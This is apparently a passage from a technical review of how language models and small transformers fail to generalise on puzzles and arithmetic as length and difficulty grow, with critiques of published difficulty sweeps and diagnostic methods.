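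Davis and colleagues also tested current language models on snowflake Sudoku, a less familiar variant played on hexagons joined edge to edge. Each hexagon is divided into six triangular cells. The digits 1 to 6 must each appear once in every hexagon and once in the six cells around any point where three hexagons meet. Each puzzle has its own random layout and can't be solved with only the two simplest kinds of deduction. The models solved 96% to 100% of these puzzles, so their Sudoku skills aren't limited to the 9×9 grid.

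Davis and colleagues' small network scored lower in a test on larger snowflakes, but its score is better evidence of generalisation. They trained it on puzzles with 4 to 6 hexagons, and it solved 77% of puzzles with 7 to 10. They know that it never trained on a puzzle of that size, whereas nobody outside the companies knows whether the language models did.

### What a difficulty curve can show

A sweep measures how reliable a model is at each level of difficulty under the conditions of the test. It is a fair way to compare two models when both are given the same puzzles and the same limits.

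A model's scores can't show where its training range ends. A model that solves very hard puzzles may have trained on equally hard ones, since companies can use the same public puzzle generators as researchers. Low scores are also ambiguous, because the model may have no procedure that works on large puzzles, or it may have one but make occasional mistakes or run out of tokens before it finishes.

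Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) used both methods on generated mathematics problems in *OMEGA*. In their sweep, the leading reasoning models of mid-2025 fell to nearly zero on the most complex problems. In a separate experiment, they trained Qwen models by reinforcement learning on problems below a complexity cutoff and tested them above it. Training improved results on medium problems but did little for the hardest. Only the second experiment measures generalisation beyond a known limit, and that limit applies only to the last stage of training.

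The shape of the accuracy curve is also weaker evidence than it seems. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) propose in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* that accuracy should decline gradually if a model carries out a real procedure, and abruptly if it relies on pattern matching. The Tower of Hanoi, one of their puzzles, is a counterexample. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves.

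Suppose a model follows the correct procedure and gets each move right with probability 0.999, however many disks there are. These are its chances of solving the whole puzzle:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

The curve falls steeply, but the model does nothing differently at twelve disks. Utsho and colleagues give the same formula for accumulated errors in their description of the puzzle, and that formula conflicts with their hypothesis.

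They also define the collapse threshold as the level at which accuracy falls fastest. Every declining curve has such a level, so finding one is not by itself evidence of a collapse.

### Three sweeps from 2026

The sweep by Utsho and colleagues, published in April 2026, tests six models on nine puzzles, including Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and Boolean satisfiability (choosing true or false for each variable so that a formula is true). The models are GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen Plus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Difficulty runs from level 1 to 5, with a sixth level for some puzzles. The result at each level is a pass, a fail (a complete but wrong answer) or a collapse (no complete, readable answer within the token limit).

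Sudoku was the hardest puzzle by this measure. Only Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro passed even the first level, and no model passed the second. The best models got much further on other puzzles. GPT-5 Pro passed all six levels of Boolean satisfiability, and DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve Rubik's Cube at level 6.

The Sudoku result warrants caution for two reasons. First, Utsho and colleagues record one outcome per model and level and state no sample size. A model with a 70% chance of passing each level would still fail at least one of five levels 83% of the time, and the failure would look like a threshold. Second, four of the six models failed the first level, which was meant to be a simple check that the model understands the rules and the answer format. They may well have failed because of the format or because the level was harder than expected. The models had to read and write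 the grid as a single string of 81 characters, where one missing digit shifts everything after it.

*Reasoning Structure* reported better Sudoku results for a related model two months later. In June 2026, *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-5's results on 21 puzzles at four levels, with five instances at each. The puzzle names match those in Simon Tatham's well-known collection, where Sudoku is called Solo and the others below are also grid puzzles. The table shows how many of the five instances GPT-5 solved, with the average number of tokens in brackets:

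| Puzzle | Trivial | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 5 (1,271) | 0 (798) | 5 (7,250) | 4 (17,960) |
| Keen | 5 (2,319) | 5 (5,098) | 5 (13,840) | 0 (40,030) |
| Dominosa | 5 (1,317) | 5 (10,460) | 5 (39,934) | 0 (21,611) |
| Galaxies | 5 (8,991) | 2 (21,186) | 0 (17,833) | 0 (5,402) |

GPT-5 failed all five easy Sudokus but solved nine of the ten harder ones, so difficulty can't explain the failures. Its answers to the easy puzzles were unusually short, which suggests that something about the prompt or the expected answer probably caused them to fail. A tester who stopped at the first failed level would have reported a collapse on easy Sudoku. With only five instances per level, a model that solves none could still have a true success rate of up to 43%.

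The third sweep, from October 2026, has much larger samples, with 128 examples of each task at each input size. Altabaa and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on inputs of 8 to 128 elements. The results therefore don't describe the strongest models of that month. The tasks are simpler than the three puzzles and include finding the symbol at a given position, adding binary numbers and tracking nested brackets.

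In the main test, the researchers switched reasoning off, so the models had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. A task counted as solved if at least one model scored 90% or more at size 128, after a correction for guessing. The models succeeded reliably only on tasks that amount to finding a single item in a list, such as checking whether a string of bits contains a 0. On longer inputs, they failed even at deciding whether a string had more 1s than 0s, a task that small transformers learned from scratch.

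GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to size 128 with reasoning switched on. The same model on the same prompts can therefore seem to fail at a few dozen elements or show no limit in the tested range, depending on whether reasoning is on.

The bracket tasks are the closest to ListOps, because the model has to keep track of which brackets are still open. GPT-5 failed them at the larger sizes even with reasoning, but Altabaa and colleagues think the answer format was probably the cause. For every point in a balanced string of brackets, the model had to list all the symbols that could legally come next. With 128 pairs of brackets, the answer consists of 257 lists, and a single wrong list makes it incorrect. A model that got each list right 99% of the time would produce a fully correct answer only 8% of the time. The failures are therefore weak evidence of how deeply nested an expression GPT-5 could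 evaluate.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Shojaee and colleagues published the best-known sweep in June 2025. They tested reasoning models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the Tower of Hanoi and three other planning puzzles. They took 25 samples at each difficulty level and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens.

The accuracy of every reasoning model tested fell to nearly zero beyond some level of complexity. The models used more reasoning tokens as difficulty increased, then fewer as they approached that point, although they were usually well below their token limit. On the Tower of Hanoi and one other puzzle, including the solution algorithm in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop problem-solving abilities that generalise, and suggested that the models' approach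 to reasoning might have a fundamental limit.

One objection was that the models ran out of room to write their answers. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) estimates that each Tower of Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens. At that rate, 64,000 tokens are enough for 6,400 moves, which covers a complete solution for 12 disks (4,095 moves) but not for 13 (8,191 moves). If a model repeated the whole list of moves so far at every step, *M* moves would take about 5*M*² tokens, and even 7 disks would need about 81,000.

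Scores of zero beyond 12 disks are therefore uninformative. But the models began to fail at 8 disks, where listing all 255 moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. The output limit can't explain these failures unless the models spent most of their tokens on repetition. The comment also reports that models of the time could write a short program that solves the puzzle for 15 disks. This shows that they could reproduce the procedure, which is in many programming textbooks, but not that they could carry it out move by move.

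The other main objection concerned River Crossing. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of the original instances have no solution. With *N* pairs and a boat for *k* people, the puzzle is solvable only if *k* ≥ 4 or *N* ≤ 2*k* − 1. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for three people whenever there were more than three pairs, so instances with six or more pairs were impossible and should not have been counted as failures.

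It doesn't remove the original finding, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs and a two-person boat, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

In July 2025, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* also reran both puzzles. On solvable River Crossing instances, reasoning models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. This is less of a reversal than it sounds, because these instances are long but require almost no planning. By the rule above, that many pairs need a boat for at least four people, which allows a simple routine for any number of pairs: two pairs cross, one pair comes back, and this repeats. Every actor always travels with their own agent, so a forbidden group never forms. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models still struggled at around 8 disks, even when the prompts asked for the solution in stages.

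The earlier calculation shows that the accuracy curve alone doesn't rule out accumulated errors as an explanation for the Tower of Hanoi results, but the position of the first mistake is evidence against it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks. If mistakes were equally likely at every move, the first one should come at about the same point in both puzzles. The model probably approached the larger puzzle differently from the start.

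Shojaee and colleagues found real weaknesses in the reasoning models of early 2025, but their evidence for a fundamental limit is poor. Some of the hardest instances had no solution, or one too long for the models to write out, and testing a few models can't show what later ones will be unable to do.

### Conditions that create or hide a collapse

A fixed token budget leaves fewer tokens for each step as puzzles get longer, so the budget alone can make accuracy collapse. In Altabaa and colleagues' test of GPT-5 with reasoning, between 3% and 25% of the binary addition answers hit the limit, depending on the input format. This happened most often at intermediate sizes, so for three of the four formats accuracy fell and then rose as the numbers got longer. Excluding the unfinished answers would have raised accuracy by as much as 58 percentage points at some sizes.

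Utsho and colleagues also used the same token limit at every difficulty level. They argue that tokens weren't the limiting factor, because longer answers were no more likely to be correct. But harder puzzles tend to produce longer answers, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. Readers often can't tell what token limit was used for published scores. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists the reported conditions for scores on mathematics and programming benchmarks, and many entries give no token limit.

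Short programs can solve all three puzzles, so a model allowed to write and run code can keep the same accuracy as the puzzles get harder, even if it would fail after a few steps by hand. Allowing code is a reasonable way to test what the model can do with its tools, but not whether it can carry out a longer procedure itself, so scores with and without code belong on separate accuracy curves.

**Input format.** *MaxSAT-Based Feedback for Guiding Vision-Language Models in Sudoku* (July 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 200 Sudokus presented as images. The model solved 45 when it was told only whether its grid was valid, and 73 when it received feedback from a MaxSAT solver, a program that tries to satisfy as many constraints as possible. Neither score measures Sudoku skill alone, because a model that misreads a clue may be trying to solve an impossible puzzle, and the solver's feedback does part of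 the solving. Asking the model to copy the starting grid as text would show how often it misreads the image.

**Repeated sampling.** A graph of the best of many attempts can show good scores at levels where a single attempt usually fails, as with pass@32 on Countdown. But extra attempts don't always help. Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with standard versions of the same models, giving both the same total number of tokens for repeated attempts. The standard models did as well or better on easy puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. On the hardest puzzles, both scored zero however many tokens they had.

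**Incomplete answers.** A model may stop early, summarise the remaining steps or offer a general method instead of the full solution. An automatic checker counts all of these as failures. Sun and colleagues found that some low scores on complex problems came from models avoiding tedious calculations rather than making arithmetic mistakes. A drop in token use on harder puzzles may be a sign of this. On Galaxies, GPT-5 used about 21,000 tokens per easy puzzle but only 5,400 per hard one. But on Keen, it used more tokens at every level and still solved none of the hard puzzles, so giving up early can't be the only cause of failure.

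Testers can check for reluctance by asking for part of the answer. In the Tower of Hanoi, they can give the model a position midway through a correct solution and ask for the next 20 moves. In ListOps, they can ask for the value of one inner list at a time. If the model gets all the parts right but not the whole, the problem lies in the length of the answer or in keeping track of the work between steps.

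## Common failure patterns and how to identify each

Exact match gives very different mistakes the same score of zero. On harder Sudokus, for example, Utsho and colleagues found duplicated digits, misread clues and unfinished grids. The table lists five failure patterns, with the usual sign of each and a check that can help confirm it.

| Pattern | Sign in the results | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse just past the training limit | Accuracy is near perfect at the last training level and very low one or two levels later | Write easy puzzles in the longer format, and try puzzles smaller than any in training |
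| Correct local steps, inconsistent whole | Each step or cell looks plausible, but together they break a rule | Check every step separately, then check them together |
| Commitment before the needed information is available | The model is confident in wrong tokens that it wrote before the ones they depend on | Make the same model write its answer in a different order |
| Attention to the wrong positions | Accuracy falls with length even though each step is simple | Strengthen attention to the right positions and see whether the errors disappear |
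| Broken format or early stop | Answers are short, cut off or unreadable | Count these answers separately, then raise the length limit or relax the format |

### Collapse just past the training limit

The share of still-correct answers that go wrong at each step distinguishes a collapse from small errors adding up. If that share jumps at the first level beyond training, the new level itself is causing the errors. Liang and colleagues found that looped models following very long chains of facts rarely recovered from a mistake, so their accuracy was roughly the chance of completing every step without one.

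Testing a model on puzzles smaller than those it trained on is useful because, if it fails, the puzzles can't have been too large for it. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained language models from scratch to transform strings of four letters, for example by moving the first letter to the end. The models did very well on strings of four letters but failed on strings of three or five, adding or dropping letters to keep their answers at four. This is less surprising than a failure after training on a range of lengths would be, because nothing in the training data showed that the length could vary.

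The paper also proves an upper bound on test error that rises with the difference between the training and test distributions. The bound can't explain these failures, because when the training and test sets share no lengths, the difference is at its maximum and the bound is at least twice the largest possible error.

In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) trained a small autoregressive transformer on two-digit addition, written as 49+07=056. The model got 92% of such sums right, but only 0.08% when the same sums were written with an extra zero in front of each number, as in 049+007=0056. The arithmetic was identical, so the drop must have come from the layout.

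### Four failures behind one score

Shintani then investigated what else prevented the model from adding three-digit numbers. The training set contained all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so it covered all 200 calculations that a single column can require (two digits plus a carry of 0 or 1). Shintani fixed one problem at a time with extra training examples, aiming each new set at the errors that remained.

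1. **Layout.** Adding the same sums in three-digit format raised accuracy on that format to 44%. This isn't generalisation, because the test sums were now in the training set, and the model evidently hadn't learned them all. Four other ways of handling positions, without the new format in training, left accuracy at about zero.
2. **The hundreds digit.** In the answer to a two-digit sum, the hundreds digit is always 0 or 1 and shows only whether there was a carry. The model treated it the same way in larger sums. Examples aimed at this mistake reversed the model's preference for the wrong digit, while an equal amount of repeated old material did not.
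3. **Combining the parts.** The model now often got the first two digits of the answer right and the last two wrong. Practice on the last two digits in the context of correct first digits raised accuracy to 54% on sums with no carry into the hundreds. Practice on the last digits alone gave 40%, and a control set of the same size gave 31%.
4. **The tens digit.** In a larger model, 95% to 97% of the remaining errors after correct first digits were in the tens digit alone. It tended to be too low when the tens column produced no carry and too high when it did. Examples aimed at this raised accuracy on the hardest sums from 66% to 82%, averaged over ten seeds.

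Exact match hid almost all of the improvement from the second repair. On sums with no carry into the hundreds, exact match rose only from 0% to 3%, but the share of answers with the first two digits right rose from 0.02% to 69%.

The stages follow the order of Shintani's repairs, so another order might have divided the problem differently. The repairs also added examples aimed at three-digit sums, so the final 82% shows that the diagnosis was useful for choosing training data, but it doesn't show that a model can reach 82% from two-digit sums alone.

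### Correct local steps with an inconsistent whole

Countdown makes it easy to distinguish wrong arithmetic from steps that use an unavailable number. *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning* (2026) tested a small transformer on three-number puzzles and let it abandon an attempt and try again. The model still failed on 51% of the puzzles: it submitted wrong arithmetic on 26%, used an unavailable number on 24%, and ran out of its budget on about 1%. Checking only the arithmetic would miss nearly half of these failures.

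Another check is to give the model a calculator. *Learning to Use Tools* (Xu and Wang, 2026) found that a language model's planning errors became much more common when puzzles had four numbers instead of three, while calculation errors were frequent at both sizes. Training the model to use a calculator raised its single-attempt accuracy from 26.4% to 35.8%. After reinforcement learning, accuracy was 56.6% with the calculator and 50.6% without it for the same amount of training. Arithmetic therefore caused some of the failures, but most remained. Some of the remaining failures could still be calculation errors, because the model had to decide when to use the calculator.

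A model can also write correct steps and a wrong answer, or wrong steps and a correct answer. In the letter puzzles of Zhao, Tan and colleagues, one operation replaces every letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end. Models trained on one order and tested on the other gave the right answer every time, but their intermediate steps were always wrong. The operations give the same result in either order, so the models could follow the familiar order and still get the right answer. On a different untrained combination, the steps were always right but the answer was almost always wrong.

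A model that fails a Sudoku puzzle usually fills the whole grid but repeats digits. Krishna and colleagues examined a third published version of TRM, which failed to solve 469 of 1,000 hard puzzles within 16 steps. Every failure was a complete grid that broke the rules. TRM chooses the highest-scoring digit for each cell separately, so it can place the same digit twice in one row.

A search tested whether the right digits were among the model's other choices. It took the four highest-scoring digits for each blank and looked for a combination that obeyed the rules, which solved 223 of the 469 puzzles. Much of this success came from the search itself, because on a grid with 24 randomly placed clues, crossing out the digits visible in a cell's row, column and box leaves only about 4.3 candidates on average. Keeping only two or three of the model's choices made little difference.

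As with the other two versions, some of these grids were unfinished. In a separate run of 512 steps, the model solved 43% of the puzzles that this version had failed at step 16. Those puzzles are hard to predict from its internal state. In the version that Krishna and colleagues studied most closely, the state was still changing about as much on puzzles it would solve later as on those it would never solve, so one has to run the model for longer to tell them apart.

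In *Speed is Confidence*, Dillon (2026) retested failed puzzles with the digits relabelled. His version of TRM could then solve 89% of them, so most of its failures, like many of HRM's, depended on the labels. The failed grids also contained many errors. The model got 94.5% of cells and 85.5% of grids right, so on average about 38% of the cells in a failed grid were wrong (5.5/14.5). A model can also end up with a grid like this by settling into a wrong stable state, as HRM can.

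Language models can lose track of the Sudoku grid when they correct themselves. *AdaC-GRPO* (2026) describes a Gemini model that wrote "My step 20 was wrong" but carried on with a mixture of revised and unrevised digits instead of returning to an earlier grid. Its final answer had two 2s in one column. Replaying the placements one at a time on a real grid would show where the first contradiction appeared. This example comes from an error analysis, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

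### Commitment before the needed information is available

An autoregressive model has to write its answer from left to right even when the start depends on the end, which is the source of the lookahead bottleneck in Countdown. A masked diffusion model can choose its own order, but it may choose badly. Kim and No call one such failure the confidence shortcut: the model fills in a digit that looks obvious before it has worked out something that the digit depends on. They studied it first in addition, where the right order is known. Consider these two sums:

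```
  2 5 3 8        2 5 3 8
+ 1 4 6 5      + 1 4 6 0
---------      ---------
  4 0 0 3        3 9 9 8
```

The two middle columns each add up to 9, so they pass on a carry only if they receive one. In the left-hand sum, 8 + 5 produces a carry that travels through both columns and changes the first digit from 3 to 4, while in the right-hand sum, 8 + 0 produces no carry. The run of nines is called a carry chain, and the column to its left, here 2 + 1, is the chain head. The correct digit at the chain head depends on whether a carry enters at the other end of the chain.

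In random sums, looking at only the three columns to the right is enough to determine a carry 99.9% of the time, because a column adds up to 9 only one time in ten. Kim and No trained a model with 350,000 parameters on 20,000 random sums of 32-digit numbers, a set that would rarely contain a carry chain longer than six. They tested it on chains of up to 28 or more while keeping the numbers the same length, which isolates one kind of structural difficulty.

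The comparison used two decoding orders on the same trained model. Confidence-first decoding always fills in the digit the model gives the highest probability. Right-to-left decoding starts with the units, so the model can compute each carry from the column it has just finished. In both cases, the model predicts every digit itself.

They also compared standard training, which hides random digits, with two methods that bring training closer to confidence-first decoding. PUMA trains the model on partly filled answers in which the most confident positions come first. PAPL still hides random digits but gives more weight to those the model already finds easy. These are the shares of sums with every digit right, with the confidence-first score before the right-to-left score:

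| Minimum chain length | Standard | PUMA | PAPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sums | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.999 / 1.000 | 0.999 / 0.999 |
| 4 | 0.998 / 1.000 | 0.868 / 1.000 | 0.914 / 0.942 |
| 12 | 0.996 / 1.000 | 0.864 / 1.000 | 0.618 / 0.724 |
| 20 | 0.984 / 1.000 | 0.826 / 1.000 | 0.462 / 0.580 |
| 24 | 0.994 / 1.000 | 0.868 / 1.000 | 0.254 / 0.308 |
| 28 | 0.992 / 1.000 | 0.908 / 1.000 | 0.026 / 0.030 |

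With standard training, changing the order raises accuracy on the longest chains only from 0.992 to 1.000, or about four sums in 500, which alone would be weak evidence. The PUMA result is much stronger, with a rise from 0.908 to 1.000. The model can clearly do the arithmetic, because changing the order removes every error.

PUMA's errors also don't increase steadily with chain length, which fits a model that ignores the chain and guesses. PAPL's errors do increase, in both orders. PAPL seems to have damaged the column-by-column calculation itself, which a better order can't repair. With a stronger PAPL setting, the model failed even on random sums.

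The wrong digits show that the models assumed an incoming carry if the chain head's own two digits added up to 10 or more, and no carry if they added up to 8 or less. In the left-hand sum, this gives 3 instead of 4. The incoming carry doesn't depend on the chain head's own digits, so the guess is right only by luck. The PUMA model filled in the chain head before any of the chain in 751 of 2,281 cases, and it followed this rule every time. It was right in 441 cases and wrong in 310, and those 310 account for 93% of its 332 failures. The model with standard training filled in the chain head that early in only 0.2% of cases.

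The same failure appears in LLaDA-8B, a general-purpose diffusion language model. On 200 sums with chains of 28, it solved 183 in confidence-first order and all 200 in right-to-left order. It gave its wrong chain-head digits an average probability of 0.96, so high confidence did not indicate that a digit was correct.

PUMA's confidence-first score on the longest chains fell to 0.730 when the model had 26 times as many parameters. In a separate test, methods that let the original model revise digits while writing raised its score from 0.901 to at most 0.951. Hiding each digit of the finished answer in turn and checking it against the rest raised the score to 0.999, but takes 33 extra predictions per round.

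### The same comparison on other puzzles

Kim and No repeated the comparison on mazes, ListOps, Countdown and Sudoku. The maze results resembled those for addition. On mazes with the longest corridors, accuracy rose from 0.930 to 1.000 with standard training and from 0.675 to 0.985 with PUMA when dead ends were ruled out first. But on some mazes with shorter corridors, doing so slightly lowered the standard model's score.

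For ListOps, the natural order is bottom-up: all the innermost operations first, then the operations that use their results. Here are the scores at the deepest training level and just beyond it, again with confidence-first before the alternative order:

| Depth | Standard | PUMA | PAPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.996 / 0.996 | 0.830 / 0.782 | 0.466 / 0.478 |
| 6 | 0.330 / 0.330 | 0.203 / 0.183 | 0.230 / 0.193 |
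| 7 | 0.013 / 0.017 | 0.010 / 0.000 | 0.033 / 0.033 |

Committing too early (the confidence shortcut) can't be the main cause of the standard model's collapse after depth 5, because bottom-up order made no real difference. Expression length may be a cause. Deeper expressions tend to be longer, and the model uses a separate learned vector for each position, some of which may have had little training. Testing long but shallow expressions would check this. Scoring each layer of operations separately would show whether the model gets even the innermost values right.

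In Countdown, the results depended on how many solutions the dataset recorded for a puzzle. These are the shares of puzzles solved in confidence-first order:

| Recorded solutions | Standard | PUMA | PAPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 0.190 | 0.219 | 0.173 |
| 4–10 | 0.519 | 0.506 | 0.494 |
| 11 or more | 0.981 | 0.364 | 0.981 |

PUMA did badly on the puzzles that were easiest for the other models. Making it finish one equation before starting the next raised its score on them only to 0.537. When Kim and No filled in a random half of a correct solution, PUMA completed 99.9% of these puzzles. They conclude that PUMA can continue a plan but has trouble starting a consistent one. It may be mixing parts of different solutions, which would explain why it does worse when a puzzle has many. But half a solution reveals a lot, and it raised even the standard model's score on puzzles with one to three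 solutions from 0.190 to 0.995.

In Sudoku, PUMA raised accuracy on blank cells from 0.629 to 0.753, and from 0.357 to 0.609 on the hardest 1% of puzzles. Confidence-first order also beat two orders taken from conventional solvers. This makes sense because the clues have often already settled a digit that looks obvious, and filling it in narrows the choices elsewhere. When adding numbers, however, a digit can look obvious while the carry that decides it is still unknown.

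The cause of failures on one puzzle may be irrelevant on another, and a training method that hurts performance on one may improve it on another. Researchers need to test the change of order on each puzzle before attributing failures there to the confidence shortcut.

### Attention to the wrong positions

A model may have learned the right operation for a symbol but attend to the wrong position to find that symbol. *Attend or Perish* (Spiegel, Štefánik et al., 2025) tested this on simple tasks such as reversing a string, adding numbers and translating symbols with a table. For each output token, a program marked the earlier tokens needed to predict it. The researchers then combined the model's attention across all its layers and measured how much of it fell on the marked tokens. In ListOps, one could mark an operator and its own arguments in the same way.

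Spiegel and colleagues trained three small language models further on short inputs and tested them on longer ones. On string reversal, Llama-3.2-1B trained on strings of up to 10 characters and reversed 96% of new strings in that range correctly, but only 54% of strings with 11 to 50 characters. It gave 4.55% of its combined attention to the marked tokens when it predicted the next character correctly and 2.36% when it didn't. On wrong predictions, its attention often remained sharply focused, but on a distant, irrelevant token. The researchers suspect that the position encoding fails at distances absent from training.

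To test whether lower attention caused the failure or was only a symptom of it, the researchers selected the parts of the model that attended most to the marked tokens on short inputs, and increased their attention to those tokens on long ones. Accuracy rose by up to 90 percentage points, which is good evidence that misplaced attention caused many of the errors. The result doesn't show that the model could have found the right positions itself, because the program supplied them. In string reversal, finding the right character is most of the task, since the model then only has to copy it. The researchers also tuned the strength of the intervention to maximise the improvement.

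Misplaced attention doesn't explain every failure. The first version of *Attend or Perish* includes a task in which the model tracks bits as instructions set or flip them. The model gave about 38% of its attention to the marked tokens when it was wrong and 19% when it was right, so it was probably attending to the right instructions but combining them incorrectly. However, it made mistakes on only 0.8% of the longer inputs, which left few errors to study. On symbol translation, two of the three models gave the marked tokens nearly the same attention for right and wrong answers.

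### Output that breaks format or stops early

Format errors can look like reasoning failures because they often become more common on harder puzzles. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, on logic puzzles about who lives in which house. It sorted the wrong answers into three kinds that an overall error rate would combine: unreadable answers, answers that contradicted the rules, and answers that a solver found consistent with the rules but that didn't match the full solution. The third kind was the most common. The first two were more noticeable on harder puzzles, and 18 of the 25 contradictory answers came from the largest puzzles.

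Diffusion language models can stop early because of the padding used in training, where identical end markers usually fill the space after short answers. *Rainbow Padding* (2025) found that models then tend to place end markers in the later positions first, which cuts off the answer before they have written it. Replacing the identical markers with a repeating series of different ones reduced the problem, and answers became longer and more accurate after only one pass of further training. If changing the padding restores accuracy, the failure came from the padding rather than the model's reasoning.

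Kim and No used this kind of padding for both ListOps and Countdown, so early end markers probably don't explain the collapse at depth 6.

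## Which changes extend generalisation, and how far

Most attempts to fix these failures change what the model writes before its answer, how many steps it runs, or which examples it trains on. Researchers have mostly tried them on tasks simpler than the three puzzles, such as copying a string or adding two numbers. A common choice is parity, where the model decides whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of 1s. As in ListOps, each step is easy but longer inputs need more steps.

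### Early experiments with scratchpads

In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained four language models, with 244 million to 64 billion parameters, on parity problems of 10 to 21 bits. All four did very well at those lengths and much worse on longer strings, regardless of model size to a large extent. In another test, every string had 30 bits and only the number of 1s varied. After training on strings with 10 to 20 ones, a model scored 100% in that range and no better than guessing outside it. It had probably learned to count all the 1s at once and match the total to an answer, which doesn't help with unfamiliar totals.

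Models trained to write a scratchpad also failed on longer strings, even though a scratchpad should prevent this. For the string 1101, the scratchpad is the running parity 1, 0, 0, 1, so each step needs only the previous parity and the next bit. The models made mistakes even in the first few steps, which had appeared many times in training on shorter strings, so they were probably using the wrong bits. Padding the strings so that the relevant distances matched those in training helped, but didn't solve the problem.

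Worked examples in the prompt were more effective. Anil and colleagues rewrote parity as a story about people flipping a coin and gave a 128-billion-parameter model a few short solutions in the prompt, without training it on the task. The model could then write correct 20-step solutions. Training it on the same stories without examples in the prompt improved its accuracy on short problems but reduced it on the longest. Training it with examples in the prompt improved accuracy on both, and its error rate then stayed roughly constant from step to step. Each step in these stories had a number and a person's name, which may have helped the model track which step it was on.

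### The RASP-L conjecture

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, proposed a way to predict which tasks and scratchpads will allow generalisation. They used RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to something one transformer layer can do. RASP-L has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Programs can compare two positions or move to the next one, but they can't do other arithmetic with positions, such as halving them.

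They conjecture that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

1. A single transformer can solve the task at every length.
2. A short RASP-L program describes the solution.
3. The training examples are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on them.

Copying a string shows how the conjecture works. Suppose all the symbols are different and the model has copied part of the string:

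a c d b > a c

After writing c, the model can continue the copy by finding the earlier c and writing the symbol that followed it, which is d. This rule is a short RASP-L program and works at any length. Models trained on up to 40 symbols copied strings of 50 perfectly.

Now suppose the string uses only two symbols:

a a b a b > a a

The next symbol should be b, but the same rule no longer gives a definite answer because a occurs three times in the original string, once before another a and twice before b. The model has to work out that it has written two symbols and needs the third. This takes arithmetic on positions, which RASP-L doesn't allow, and the models failed on longer strings.

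Parity has no short RASP-L program either, because the usual method needs one step per bit. Zhou and colleagues gave it one by adding labels and a scratchpad. For the bits 00110, the input and output are:

a0 b0 c1 d1 e0 > + c − d +

The model starts with + for even, then finds each 1 by its label and switches the sign, without having to count positions. Some of the models trained on strings of up to 30 bits solved every 50-bit test string, as did all of the models trained on up to 40 bits.

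Labels also helped with addition. When the digits were in reverse order, most models trained on more than 40 digits could add 50-digit numbers, even with the longest possible carry chains. In the normal order, models could do this only if the training set deliberately included long carry chains, as the third condition would suggest.

A scratchpad can also make a task harder. A short RASP-L program can find the most common symbol in a list, and models trained on lists of at most 10 symbols still had a median accuracy of 50% on lists of 60. Adding a scratchpad reduced accuracy on this task, whether or not it required sorting the symbols.

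The conjecture is useful for designing formats, but it can't predict how far a model will generalise. Applying it also requires finding the program, and failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. The experiments also removed one common cause of failure by shifting the training examples so that they covered every position used in the test.

### A fixed set of symbols and an unlimited one

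In principle, a transformer with a long enough scratchpad can carry out any computation. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (April 2026) asked whether it can learn to do so in a way that extends to longer problems. They prove that, with a fixed set of symbols, length generalisation is guaranteed only for problems in the class TC⁰, which are roughly those that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve at any input size. A transformer without a scratchpad is already limited to TC⁰, so the scratchpad adds nothing to this guarantee.

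The result matters for ListOps because ListOps includes evaluating Boolean formulas. When an expression contains only 0s and 1s, MIN is the same as AND and MAX is the same as OR. Complexity theorists believe that evaluating Boolean formulas of arbitrary depth is outside TC⁰. If they are right, no scratchpad with a fixed set of symbols can guarantee generalisation to every depth. A model may still succeed well beyond its training range, and the proof assumes an idealised form of learning rather than ordinary gradient training.

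The limit disappears when the supply of symbols is unlimited. Kraus and colleagues add a different label, called a signpost, after each input symbol, much like the letters in the parity example. They prove that a transformer can then learn to simulate any Turing machine (a simple model of a general-purpose computer) at any length. The scratchpad grows only in proportion to the machine's running time and the length of the input.

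Signposts alone aren't enough, because the model also has to find the latest value of a memory cell that has changed several times. Suppose cell 12 starts at 0 and changes to 1, back to 0 and then to 1 again. If the scratchpad lists only the new values, all the entries for cell 12 match equally well, and the model has to find the last one. Kraus and colleagues record the changes instead:

12: 0 → 1, 12: 1 → 0, 12: 0 → 1

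The cell changed to 1 twice and from 1 once, so it must now contain 1. The model can compute this by counting the changes, without identifying which entry came last.

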